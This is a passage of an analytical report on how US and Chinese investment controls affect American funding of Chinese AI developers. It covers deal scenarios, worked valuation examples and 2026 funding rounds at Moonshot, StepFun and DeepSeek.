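There is no report that the April requirement covers public offerings. A company chooses the investors who commit to an offering in advance, so officials could tell it to turn the Boston manager away, but it cannot choose who buys its shares on the exchange afterwards. Zhou says the 2021 security review measures cover purchases of a domestic company's shares on a stock exchange when national security is involved, but it is unclear how this applies to a Cayman Islands company listed in Hong Kong. A small passive holding seems unlikely to prompt a review in either case.

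### The results side by side

| Deal | US rule in force | US proposal | Chinese controls | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fund buys 3 per cent of a Beijing developer | Allowed with a report | Banned | Approval needed if regulators have instructed the company; otherwise probably allowed | Depends on Beijing |
| US endowment backs a Hong Kong fund that buys the same stake | Endowment reports the deal or keeps its money out | Endowment must keep its money out | Depends on how officials define American capital | Fund can probably buy, most safely without the endowment's money |
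| US holder buys more of a large platform | Banned | Banned | Approval reportedly needed at ByteDance; unknown elsewhere | Blocked |
| US company buys a start-up that moved to Singapore | Probably allowed after a full buyout and the closure of the Shanghai office | Probably the same | Review likely; officials could reverse the deal after completion | Possible, with a serious risk of reversal |
| US manager buys in a Hong Kong offering | Exempt if settlement follows the listing | Probably exempt | No reported ban; officials could intervene before the listing | Probably allowed |
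| US manager buys on the exchange afterwards | Exempt | Exempt | Probably no obstacle | Allowed |

### Why the stricter rule decides

An American investment in a Chinese AI company needs permission from both governments. The Treasury can fine a fund even if China approved its investment, and the Chinese company may still have to refuse a deal that is lawful in the United States. The stricter rule therefore decides each case. For the 3 per cent stake, the obstacle today is the April requirement, if it applies. If the US proposal took effect, the American ban would block the investment whatever Beijing decided.

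An invented set of 100 offers shows what happens when one government relaxes its rules. Suppose the US rules stop 60 of the offers and the Chinese rules would stop 70, with 50 offers on both lists. Together they stop 80:

60 + 70 − 50 = 80

If Washington abolished its rules, only 10 more deals could go ahead, because Beijing would still stop 70. If Beijing abolished its rules instead, 20 more could go ahead. If both abolished their rules, all 80 could go ahead. The more the two sets of rules overlap, the fewer deals either government can release by relaxing its rules alone. If one government stops everything that the other stops, the more lenient one could repeal its rules without releasing any deals.

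If the US ban takes effect as drafted, a Chinese offer in trade negotiations to drop the April requirement would do little for American venture funds, because they still could not buy into private Chinese AI developers. Those developers would likewise gain little if the US relaxed its ban but China kept the requirement.

Beijing reportedly decides on requests for permission, while the US Treasury mostly leaves investors to apply its rule themselves. Sidley notes that even the advisory opinions planned under the COINS Act would not bind the Treasury. The same step can also affect a deal's standing with both governments. Closing the Singapore start-up's Shanghai office, for example, makes the deal safer under the US rules but may make it riskier under China's.

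This reasoning also applies only to American investors. If the Hong Kong fund in the second example has no American partners or decision-makers, it needs nothing from the US government.

### How a blocked exit lowers today's price

A venture investor makes most of its money when it sells its stake. If a government may block or reverse that sale, the stake is worth less from the start. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

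A fund expects to sell its stake in a Chinese start-up to an American company for $100 million in five years, and it wants a return of 20 per cent a year. With no political risk, the most it would pay today is:

$100 million ÷ 1.2⁵ = $40.2 million

Now add a one-in-five chance that Beijing blocks the sale and a one-in-eight chance that Washington does. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the sale survives both is:

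0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7

That leaves a 30 per cent chance of a block. Suppose the fund could then sell to a Chinese buyer for only $40 million. The average result is $82 million, and the price falls accordingly:

(0.7 × $100 million + 0.3 × $40 million) ÷ 1.2⁵ = $33.0 million

The risk has lowered the price by 18 per cent. As long as the fallback sale happens at the same time as the planned one, the discount depends on two things, the chance of a block and the share of the value lost if it happens:

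discount = 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent

The discount would rise to about 22 per cent if the fund needed two more years to find the Chinese buyer, and to 30 per cent if a block made the stake worthless.

This lowers the price founders get for shares when they raise money. A start-up that could have sold 10 per cent of its shares for $30 million would have to sell about 12.2 per cent to raise the same sum. Chinese and Gulf investors may ask for a discount too, because they also lose a possible buyer if the best offer would have come from an American company. Their discount should be smaller if they expect to sell their shares on a stock exchange.

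The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody outside the two governments has much basis for estimating. It also assumes that the fund cares only about the average result. A fund with a few large holdings might demand a bigger discount or refuse to invest, since one blocked sale could ruin its overall return.

### What contracts can and cannot do

Lawyers can divide some of these risks between buyer and seller before anyone pays. Zhou advises parties to assess before signing, and certainly before completing the deal, whether they need a Chinese security filing. He also wants founders and investors to consider early where research takes place, who owns the intellectual property, and whether key staff could move. The usual method is a contract condition that lets either side withdraw if approval does not arrive by a fixed date. For the Texas company, the required approval could be clearance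 by the NDRC's review office, but for the 3 per cent stake, lawyers would have to write a condition about an approval procedure that nobody has published.

Representations, statements of fact that one party guarantees, help mostly with the US rule. The California fund would want the Beijing developer to guarantee its compute figures and what it says about its customers, owners, and plans for the money. *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment*, Paul, Weiss' analysis of the draft behind the present rule, notes that an investor who discovered too late that a deal was covered would have to explain why it had not known and describe its earlier checks. The fund should therefore keep the developer's answers even if the deal seems harmless.

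The fund would also benefit from a guarantee that no Chinese regulator has told the company to refuse American money. But a founder who has received private guidance may be unwilling to reveal it to a foreign investor, and if the founder refused to sign, the fund still would not know whether any guidance existed.

For deals affected by China's rules on investment abroad, Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, by lawyers at Freshfields, recommends looking more closely at everyone with Chinese ties, planning earlier for regulators, and giving more attention to sanctions. It adds that penalties under the rules include personal liability. The Texas company should therefore ask about the founders' own legal position as well as the start-up's.

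Refund and unwinding clauses determine who bears the loss if a government intervenes. In the Beijing deal, the company could agree to buy back the fund's shares for $30 million if a regulator ordered the fund to leave. That promise is worth little if the company has already spent the money on computing. The Texas company could put $100 million of its $500 million price in an account controlled by a third party for 18 months, to be paid to the sellers only if no order arrived. But China's security review has no deadline for deals that the parties did not file, so an order could arrive after the sellers have been paid.

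An unwinding clause can also set out practical steps, such as keeping the start-up's code, customer data and staff separate from the buyer's until the main regulatory risks have passed. This would make the business easier to return, but it delays the benefits of the acquisition, and a buyer that wants the engineers to work on its own products immediately may not accept it.

As a standard precaution, foreign funds with American staff adopt recusal rules that keep US persons out of any deal they could not lawfully make themselves. Rhodium Group expects the proposal's reporting duty for American executives to complicate this. The COINS Act is more lenient in one respect. According to Sidley, its restriction on directing other people's deals does not cover foreign investors' commitments to foreign funds. An American at a Gulf sovereign wealth fund could therefore help decide to invest in the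 Hong Kong fund, but not to buy the Beijing developer's shares directly.

Recusal works only if the fund has other people with the authority and knowledge to decide. It also doesn't change where the money comes from, which may be what Chinese officials care about.

None of these terms binds either government. A contract cannot make a banned purchase lawful, and a seller's guarantee does not protect a buyer who already knew it was false. If Chinese officials accused an American investor of breaking off a normal transaction, a clause allowing withdrawal when a government forbids the deal might help the investor argue that it left on agreed terms, but the officials would not have to accept the argument. The Texas company could promise to cover any fine imposed on the founders, but it could not protect them from a restriction on leaving China.

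## What has happened to American money in Chinese AI

American venture investment in China had collapsed before either government's controls took effect. The best-known Chinese AI developers have still raised billions of dollars since April 2026, and nearly all the publicly named investors are Chinese.

### The fall since 2018

For about two decades, funds that invest in dollars brought Chinese start-ups capital and other resources. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) describes this arrangement as good for both sides. US venture investment in China peaked at an estimated $17.4 billion in 2018 and fell below $4 billion in 2019, five years before the US outbound investment rule. Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter* attributes these estimates to Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations, which blamed the fall on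 both political uncertainty and a cooler market for Chinese technology companies.

Funding rounds in mainland China that US venture firms joined totaled $8.26 billion in 2022, $3.93 billion in 2023 and $280 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024).

This method exaggerates the American contribution because it counts the whole round, including money from other investors. One $2 billion round at Nanjing Xiyin, an apparel company, made up more than half of the 2023 total, and its backers included Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. Investment in technology, media and telecommunications, the category closest to AI, fell faster than the total. It dropped about 80 per cent, from about $3.3 billion in 2022, which was 40 per cent of that year's total, to $653 million in 2023.

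In the first quarter of 2025, the first in which the US rule applied, American investors supplied less than 2 per cent of the venture money for Chinese technology companies, according to data from the firm Dealroom cited in China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). The total was $6.9 billion, so the American share was under $140 million.

None of these figures covers AI alone. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a study from the data company PitchBook, does, but it doesn't separate American investors from other foreign ones. Rounds with a foreign investor made up 9 to 10 per cent of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak between 2018 and 2021. The last column of the table multiplies the two columns before it.

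| Period | AI venture deals in China | Total value | Share of value in rounds with a foreign investor | Value of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,019 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.29 billion |
| 2025 | 1,013 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.75 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | 286 | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $1.97 billion |

Foreign participation was therefore higher in the first year of the US rule than two years earlier. This is some evidence against a general withdrawal of foreign money from Chinese AI, but American investors could have left while other foreign investors arrived.

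The jump in early 2026 depends on about eight deals, the 2.9 per cent of 286 that had a foreign investor, so one large round could have produced it. The largest round of the period, $2 billion for the smart-glasses company Rokid, was 22 per cent of the total value, whether or not foreign investors took part. The series also ends 12 days before Bloomberg reported the April instruction, so it provides almost no information about the instruction's effect.

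Databases of private deals contain errors too. PitchBook lists a $700 million investment in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer, in August 2025, which would be nearly 7 per cent of that year's total. But press reports describe a June 2026 round as DeepSeek's first outside investment.

### How a fund split changes the figures

Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms in California, announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese arm. The arm became an independent firm, HSG (also called HongShan), which has backed Moonshot and Manus. S&P Global cites a Nikkei report that firms such as Sequoia were responding to growing pressure from their own investors.

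A split of this kind can make American investment appear to fall when the amount of American money has not changed. Suppose Sequoia's Chinese partners invested $20 million in a start-up in 2022 and another $20 million as HSG in 2024, with American endowments supplying $10 million each time. A database that classifies investors by the firm's home country would record $20 million of American investment in 2022 and none in 2024.

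In the week of the announcement, Osawa wrote in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* that American capital had suddenly stopped flowing to Chinese venture and private equity funds, and considered this more important than the split itself. The drop would take years to show up fully in start-ups' accounts, because venture funds typically invest their partners' commitments over several years. The US rule lets funds keep drawing on binding commitments that investors made before 2 January 2025. Some American money may therefore still be reaching Chinese AI companies through funds that no longer look American.

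These withdrawals came two months before President Biden signed the executive order behind the US rule, but the prospect of controls may have influenced them. American politicians had been discussing such controls for years, and a pension fund that expected a ban had good reason to avoid a ten-year commitment to a Chinese fund. If many investors reasoned this way, expectation of the rule reduced investment before it was issued, and a comparison that starts in January 2025 would miss that part of its effect.

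Alison Adams of the consulting firm Meketa gave S&P Global other explanations. She said that American subsidies had made investments in the United States and nearby countries more attractive, and that the Chinese government's spending on its own technology companies had discouraged American investors from competing.

### What the Treasury's 100 notifications leave out

The most direct official figure is the U.S. Treasury's count of about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. It covers semiconductors as well as AI, and the Treasury has not published a breakdown between the two or the amounts invested. A $100,000 stake counts the same as a $100 million stake, and several investors in the same round may each have to file a notification.

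The count excludes most of the activity that would help someone judge the rule's effect:

- deals that investors abandoned because of the rule;
- purchases of listed shares, which are exempt;
- investments in developers whose models fall below the reporting thresholds;
- deals that investors should have reported but did not, such as Amidi's.

The U.S. Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or that nobody reported, but it gives no number for them.

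Comparing the Treasury's notifications with PitchBook's figures shows how incomplete both counts are. The Treasury received 100 notifications in 21 months, or about 57 a year. According to Tng and George, foreigners of any nationality joined fewer than 3 per cent of Chinese AI deals in recent years, or at most about 30 of the 1,013 deals in 2025. The Treasury's figure is higher even though it covers only investors with duties under American law. Chip deals and duplicate reports could explain some of the gap. So could joint ventures, some loans and investments by foreign subsidiaries, which the rule covers but a venture database may miss or class differently.

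After the rule took effect, American investors reported about five private investments a month in Chinese AI and chip companies, so it is fairly safe to conclude that they did not stop making them altogether.

### Moonshot's rounds since April

Moonshot is the best documented of the companies that Bloomberg named in April, and it shows no sign of being short of money. In January 2026 it raised $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By August it was asking investors to value it at $50 billion.

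Moonshot AI was close to completing a funding round of about $2 billion in May. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), the investors included the Chinese delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, and the Chinese private equity firm CPE. Yicai Global also lists the Beijing AI Industry Fund, so several of the new shareholders were state-owned.

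Moonshot then released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the company's valuation rose sharply. On 22 July, *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the company was about to close a round at a $30 billion valuation. A week later, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, in an article that ChinaTechNews carried as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The company had set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion.

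Bloomberg did not name the July investors, so the claim that Chinese money replaced American money at Moonshot rests mainly on the May round. Some foreign-funded investors had also stayed. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) lists HSG, IDG, 5Y, Capital Today and ZhenFund among the existing backers, who could stay on through the planned joint venture. These firms run dollar funds, which are not necessarily American.

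A rising valuation can also hide a cost. In May, Moonshot sold about 10 per cent of itself for $2 billion, which implies a value of $18 billion before the investment. Suppose competition from American bidders would have pushed that to $20 billion. The new investors would then have received:

$2 billion ÷ ($20 billion + $2 billion) = 9.1 per cent

The founders and earlier investors would have kept another 0.9 per cent of the company. At August's $50 billion valuation, that is worth about $450 million, ignoring dilution from later rounds. Someone looking only at the company's price, which doubled and then more than doubled again, would not notice the loss.

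American law may have kept Americans out of the July round anyway. The US rule would have prohibited the investment if training K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁵ operations. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and of distilling American models. If Moonshot did distil American models, the operations used to train them would also count towards K3's total. The accusations could deter an American fund whatever Beijing decided, because the US government might later sanction Moonshot.

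### StepFun, ByteDance and DeepSeek

StepFun also raised more after the April report than before it. It raised over 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The May investors included the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the device manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, the image-sensor company OmniVision, and the Hong Kong government's investment company. Tencent invested for the third time.

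Guo (2026), in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念*, connects that list to StepFun's business. The company puts its models into phones and cars, and more than 42 million devices already use them. Hardware manufacturers that invest therefore gain a supplier as well as a stake, and they can bring StepFun customers and technical cooperation. For a company in this industry, a Chinese phone manufacturer may be more useful than a California venture firm.

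StepFun finished removing its offshore structure in April and was preparing to apply for a Hong Kong listing in June, at a valuation of up to $12 billion. On 4 December, the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 relayed a Reuters report that StepFun and another Shanghai company, Infinigence, had suspended their listings after the fall of Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary. Regulators were widening their examination of technology investments Chen had supported. Neither the American rule nor the April instruction caused the suspensions, though a company that relies on local state support is more exposed to such an investigation.

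ByteDance offers less evidence, because its share buyback doesn't test whether the Chinese government would let a new American investor in.

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it had not relied on American venture funds and Bloomberg did not name it among the companies that had received instructions. It raised $7.4 billion in June at a valuation above $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026), which summarizes a Fortune article. Commercial investors accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years, while the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund received voting rights and no such restriction on selling.

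Those terms suggest that investors were competing for DeepSeek's shares, which would be surprising if capital were generally scarce. They also gave the state fund more influence than the private investors got. DeepSeek reportedly raised the money largely so that it could offer stock options at a competitive valuation and keep its researchers, whom rival start-ups were trying to hire.

The table gives the main rounds. Valuations include the new money unless it says otherwise or the press reports leave the point unclear.

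| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | January | $700 million | $10 billion |
| Moonshot | May | About $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Moonshot | July | $3.5 billion | $35 billion (basis unclear) |
| Moonshot | August | Not reported | $50 billion before the new money |
| StepFun | January | Over 5 billion yuan | Not reported |
| StepFun | May | Nearly $2.5 billion | Not reported |
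| DeepSeek | June | $7.4 billion | Over $50 billion |

From May to July the three companies raised about $15.4 billion, almost 50% more than the total PitchBook recorded for all Chinese AI venture deals in 2025. Chinese investors could evidently supply this much money once they wanted the shares.

### Who supplied the money instead

American investors left a smaller funding gap in Chinese AI than the fall from $17.4 billion suggests, because that figure covered every industry. Even at the peak, according to PitchBook, rounds with no foreign investor made up more than 90 per cent of the value of Chinese AI deals. State money began growing well before 2026. Tng and George found that government-linked investors joined fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Companies and their venture arms have also become more important investors, especially in chips and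 hardware.

PitchBook's *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (Tan, Tng and George, 2026) predicted that China's private markets would "turn inward" in 2026. The large funding rounds of May and June fit that prediction.

For now, there is much better evidence that Chinese technology groups and state bodies are replacing American investors than that Gulf investors are. Gulf investors are the replacement people usually suggest, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund invested in MiniMax, but none of the investors named in the 2026 rounds above is from the Gulf. The published lists are partial, so Gulf funds may have taken part without being named.

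At the largest developers, the investors replacing Americans seem to be mostly Chinese, so persuading European and Gulf governments to adopt matching controls would achieve little. This weakens the common objection to the US rule that investors from third countries will simply take the Americans' place. But the evidence seems to support another common objection, that Chinese companies can get the money elsewhere.

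American savers still own part of these companies indirectly. Alibaba and Tencent are shareholders in Moonshot, and Americans can lawfully buy their listed shares. An American pension fund may therefore own a very small part of Moonshot without making any investment that the US rule covers.

### Smaller start-ups

The success of three famous companies is little evidence that a start-up can raise $5 million. Tng and George found that early-stage AI investment in China fell by 68 per cent, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while all Chinese AI venture investment fell by 55 per cent. Early-stage companies' share of the total therefore dropped from about 45 per cent to 31 per cent.

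However, "early-stage" is a rough guide to size. PitchBook puts Moonshot's $1 billion round of February 2024 in that category, along with StepFun's January 2026 round. The fall for small companies could be steeper than the figures show, because a few very large companies inflate the later totals.

At the pace of early 2026, China would have about 1,020 AI deals in 2026, nearly the same as in 2025, but their total value would roughly triple. Recent deals often appear in databases late, so the final count may be higher. The extra money was going into larger rounds, and the median AI deal grew from $5.6 million in 2025 to $7.4 million in early 2026.

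The recovery looked broader across all Chinese industries. In the first four months of 2026, the number of venture deals rose 60 per cent from a year earlier and their total value rose 206 per cent, according to Mondo Visione's *China VC Funding Value More Than Triples During January-April 2026, Finds GlobalData* (2026). Small companies outside AI may have shared in the recovery.

Nearly all of the early-stage figures cover a period before the April instruction, so it does not explain their weakness. The US rule is only a slightly better explanation. It does not cover developers of very small models, which are likely to be found among the youngest start-ups, and most of the fall in total AI investment had happened by 2023.

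Small companies may also miss an American investor's advice and introductions more than Moonshot would, but the available figures measure only money.

### Hong Kong as the way out, and the way in

Stock market listings have become the main way for investors in Chinese AI to get their money back, and for Americans to put money in. Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules provides a route for technology companies that may not yet make a profit. *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026) reports that a surge in listings under Chapter 18C, driven by AI, helped the exchange overtake New York in money raised from new listings.

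Four Chinese AI and chip companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and together raised $2.4 billion. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was worth about $6.6 billion when it listed and about $66 billion by early September. Americans who bought listed shares early could have made large gains, even though the US rule restricts purchases of unlisted shares.

Moonshot also wants to go public in Hong Kong. Press reports in early September said that it had filed confidentially, with Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese bank CICC helping to arrange the offering. China Money Network reported that Moonshot aimed to raise $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, put the figure at $5 billion. The US rule allows Goldman's role as long as the bank acquires no shares itself.

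Constantin argues that American controls stopped chips but not capital. That is true of export controls, but the outbound investment rule does restrict capital. The gap in American policy is that rule's exception for listed shares. If Moonshot sells $5 billion of shares in Hong Kong and Americans buy a fifth of them, it will receive $1 billion of American money that it might have been unable to accept in a private round, though little American advice would come with it.

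The listing route depends heavily on Beijing. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that Moonshot first asked for a waiver to keep its offshore structure, then gave up when approval looked unlikely. On 29 July its main mainland company became a joint stock company, the form it needs to list. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* could not confirm from company records that the rest of the reorganisation was complete. The reorganisation was still under way in mid-November.

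The Hong Kong exchange counted more than 350 companies waiting to list there in January and 410 by the end of May. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) links Moonshot's interest in a second listing in Shanghai to this backlog and to the company's need for cash. DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. Foreigners have less access to mainland exchanges, so a shift from Hong Kong to Shanghai would reduce American investment even without a ban by either government.

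There is much less data on acquisitions. S&P Global (2025) counted $2.9 billion of mergers and acquisitions with private equity or venture backing in mainland China in the first half of 2025, against $4.9 billion in all of 2024. The market was therefore recovering before the Manus order, but those figures cover every industry. Even Manus, the best-known blocked sale, reportedly found a buyer when Tencent and other former shareholders bought it back from Meta. No comparable figures yet show whether American companies have stopped bidding for Chinese-founded AI start-ups.

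### Why the effects are hard to separate

American investors had several reasons to leave at the same time. Even a fund with no political worries might have invested less, because it could expect to wait longer for its money. The value of exits from Chinese AI companies, mostly through listings, fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023. The median wait has grown from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten.

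The AI boom had opposing effects on American investment in Chinese AI. AI companies received 61 per cent of the world's venture investment in 2025, up from 30 per cent in 2022, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). The boom made investors keener on companies such as Moonshot, and that enthusiasm could hide any harm from the controls. It also gave American funds plenty of AI companies to back at home.

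A researcher could try to remove these influences by comparing companies that a rule affects with similar ones that it doesn't. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among affected companies − change among unaffected companies

Suppose Americans joined 10 per cent of funding rounds at affected companies before the US rule and 4 per cent afterwards, while their participation at unaffected companies fell from 8 to 5 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The calculation is:

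(4 − 10) − (5 − 8) = −3 percentage points

Half of the six-point fall would then be due to the rule and half to whatever was also reducing investment elsewhere. None of the investment figures above comes from such a comparison, so they cannot be used to separate the rule's effect from other causes.

The rule's effect is hard to measure by comparing developers just above the US compute threshold of 10²³ operations with those just below it, because companies rarely publish their training records. The comparison would also underestimate the effect if some American funds avoid all Chinese AI, including developers below the threshold.

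The April instruction is even harder to study. Nobody outside the government has a full list of the companies that received it or knows when each one did. Officials appear to have chosen prominent companies, which were likely to attract more money than others anyway. Simply comparing the two groups could make it look as if the instruction helped Moonshot raise money, when the real cause was Kimi K3.

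Timing helps a little in separating the effects of the two countries' controls. From January 2025 until about April 2026, the American rule applied without the Chinese instruction, so the instruction could not have caused changes in that period. Since then, a private American investment in a large developer may face both. If the investment doesn't happen, the public can't tell which government stopped it, or whether the fund was ever interested. Funding rounds at developers below the American thresholds would be more informative, because only the Chinese instruction could keep Americans out of them. If Americans still join those rounds, the instruction probably reaches few companies.

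The number of deals is also very small. If about 30 Chinese AI deals a year have a foreign investor, chance alone could easily move the count by five or six, roughly the square root of 30. Even a fall to 20 in one year would be weak evidence of a policy effect, and even fewer deals have an American investor. The October proposal may be harder still to evaluate, because there may be few private American investments left to stop by the time it takes effect.
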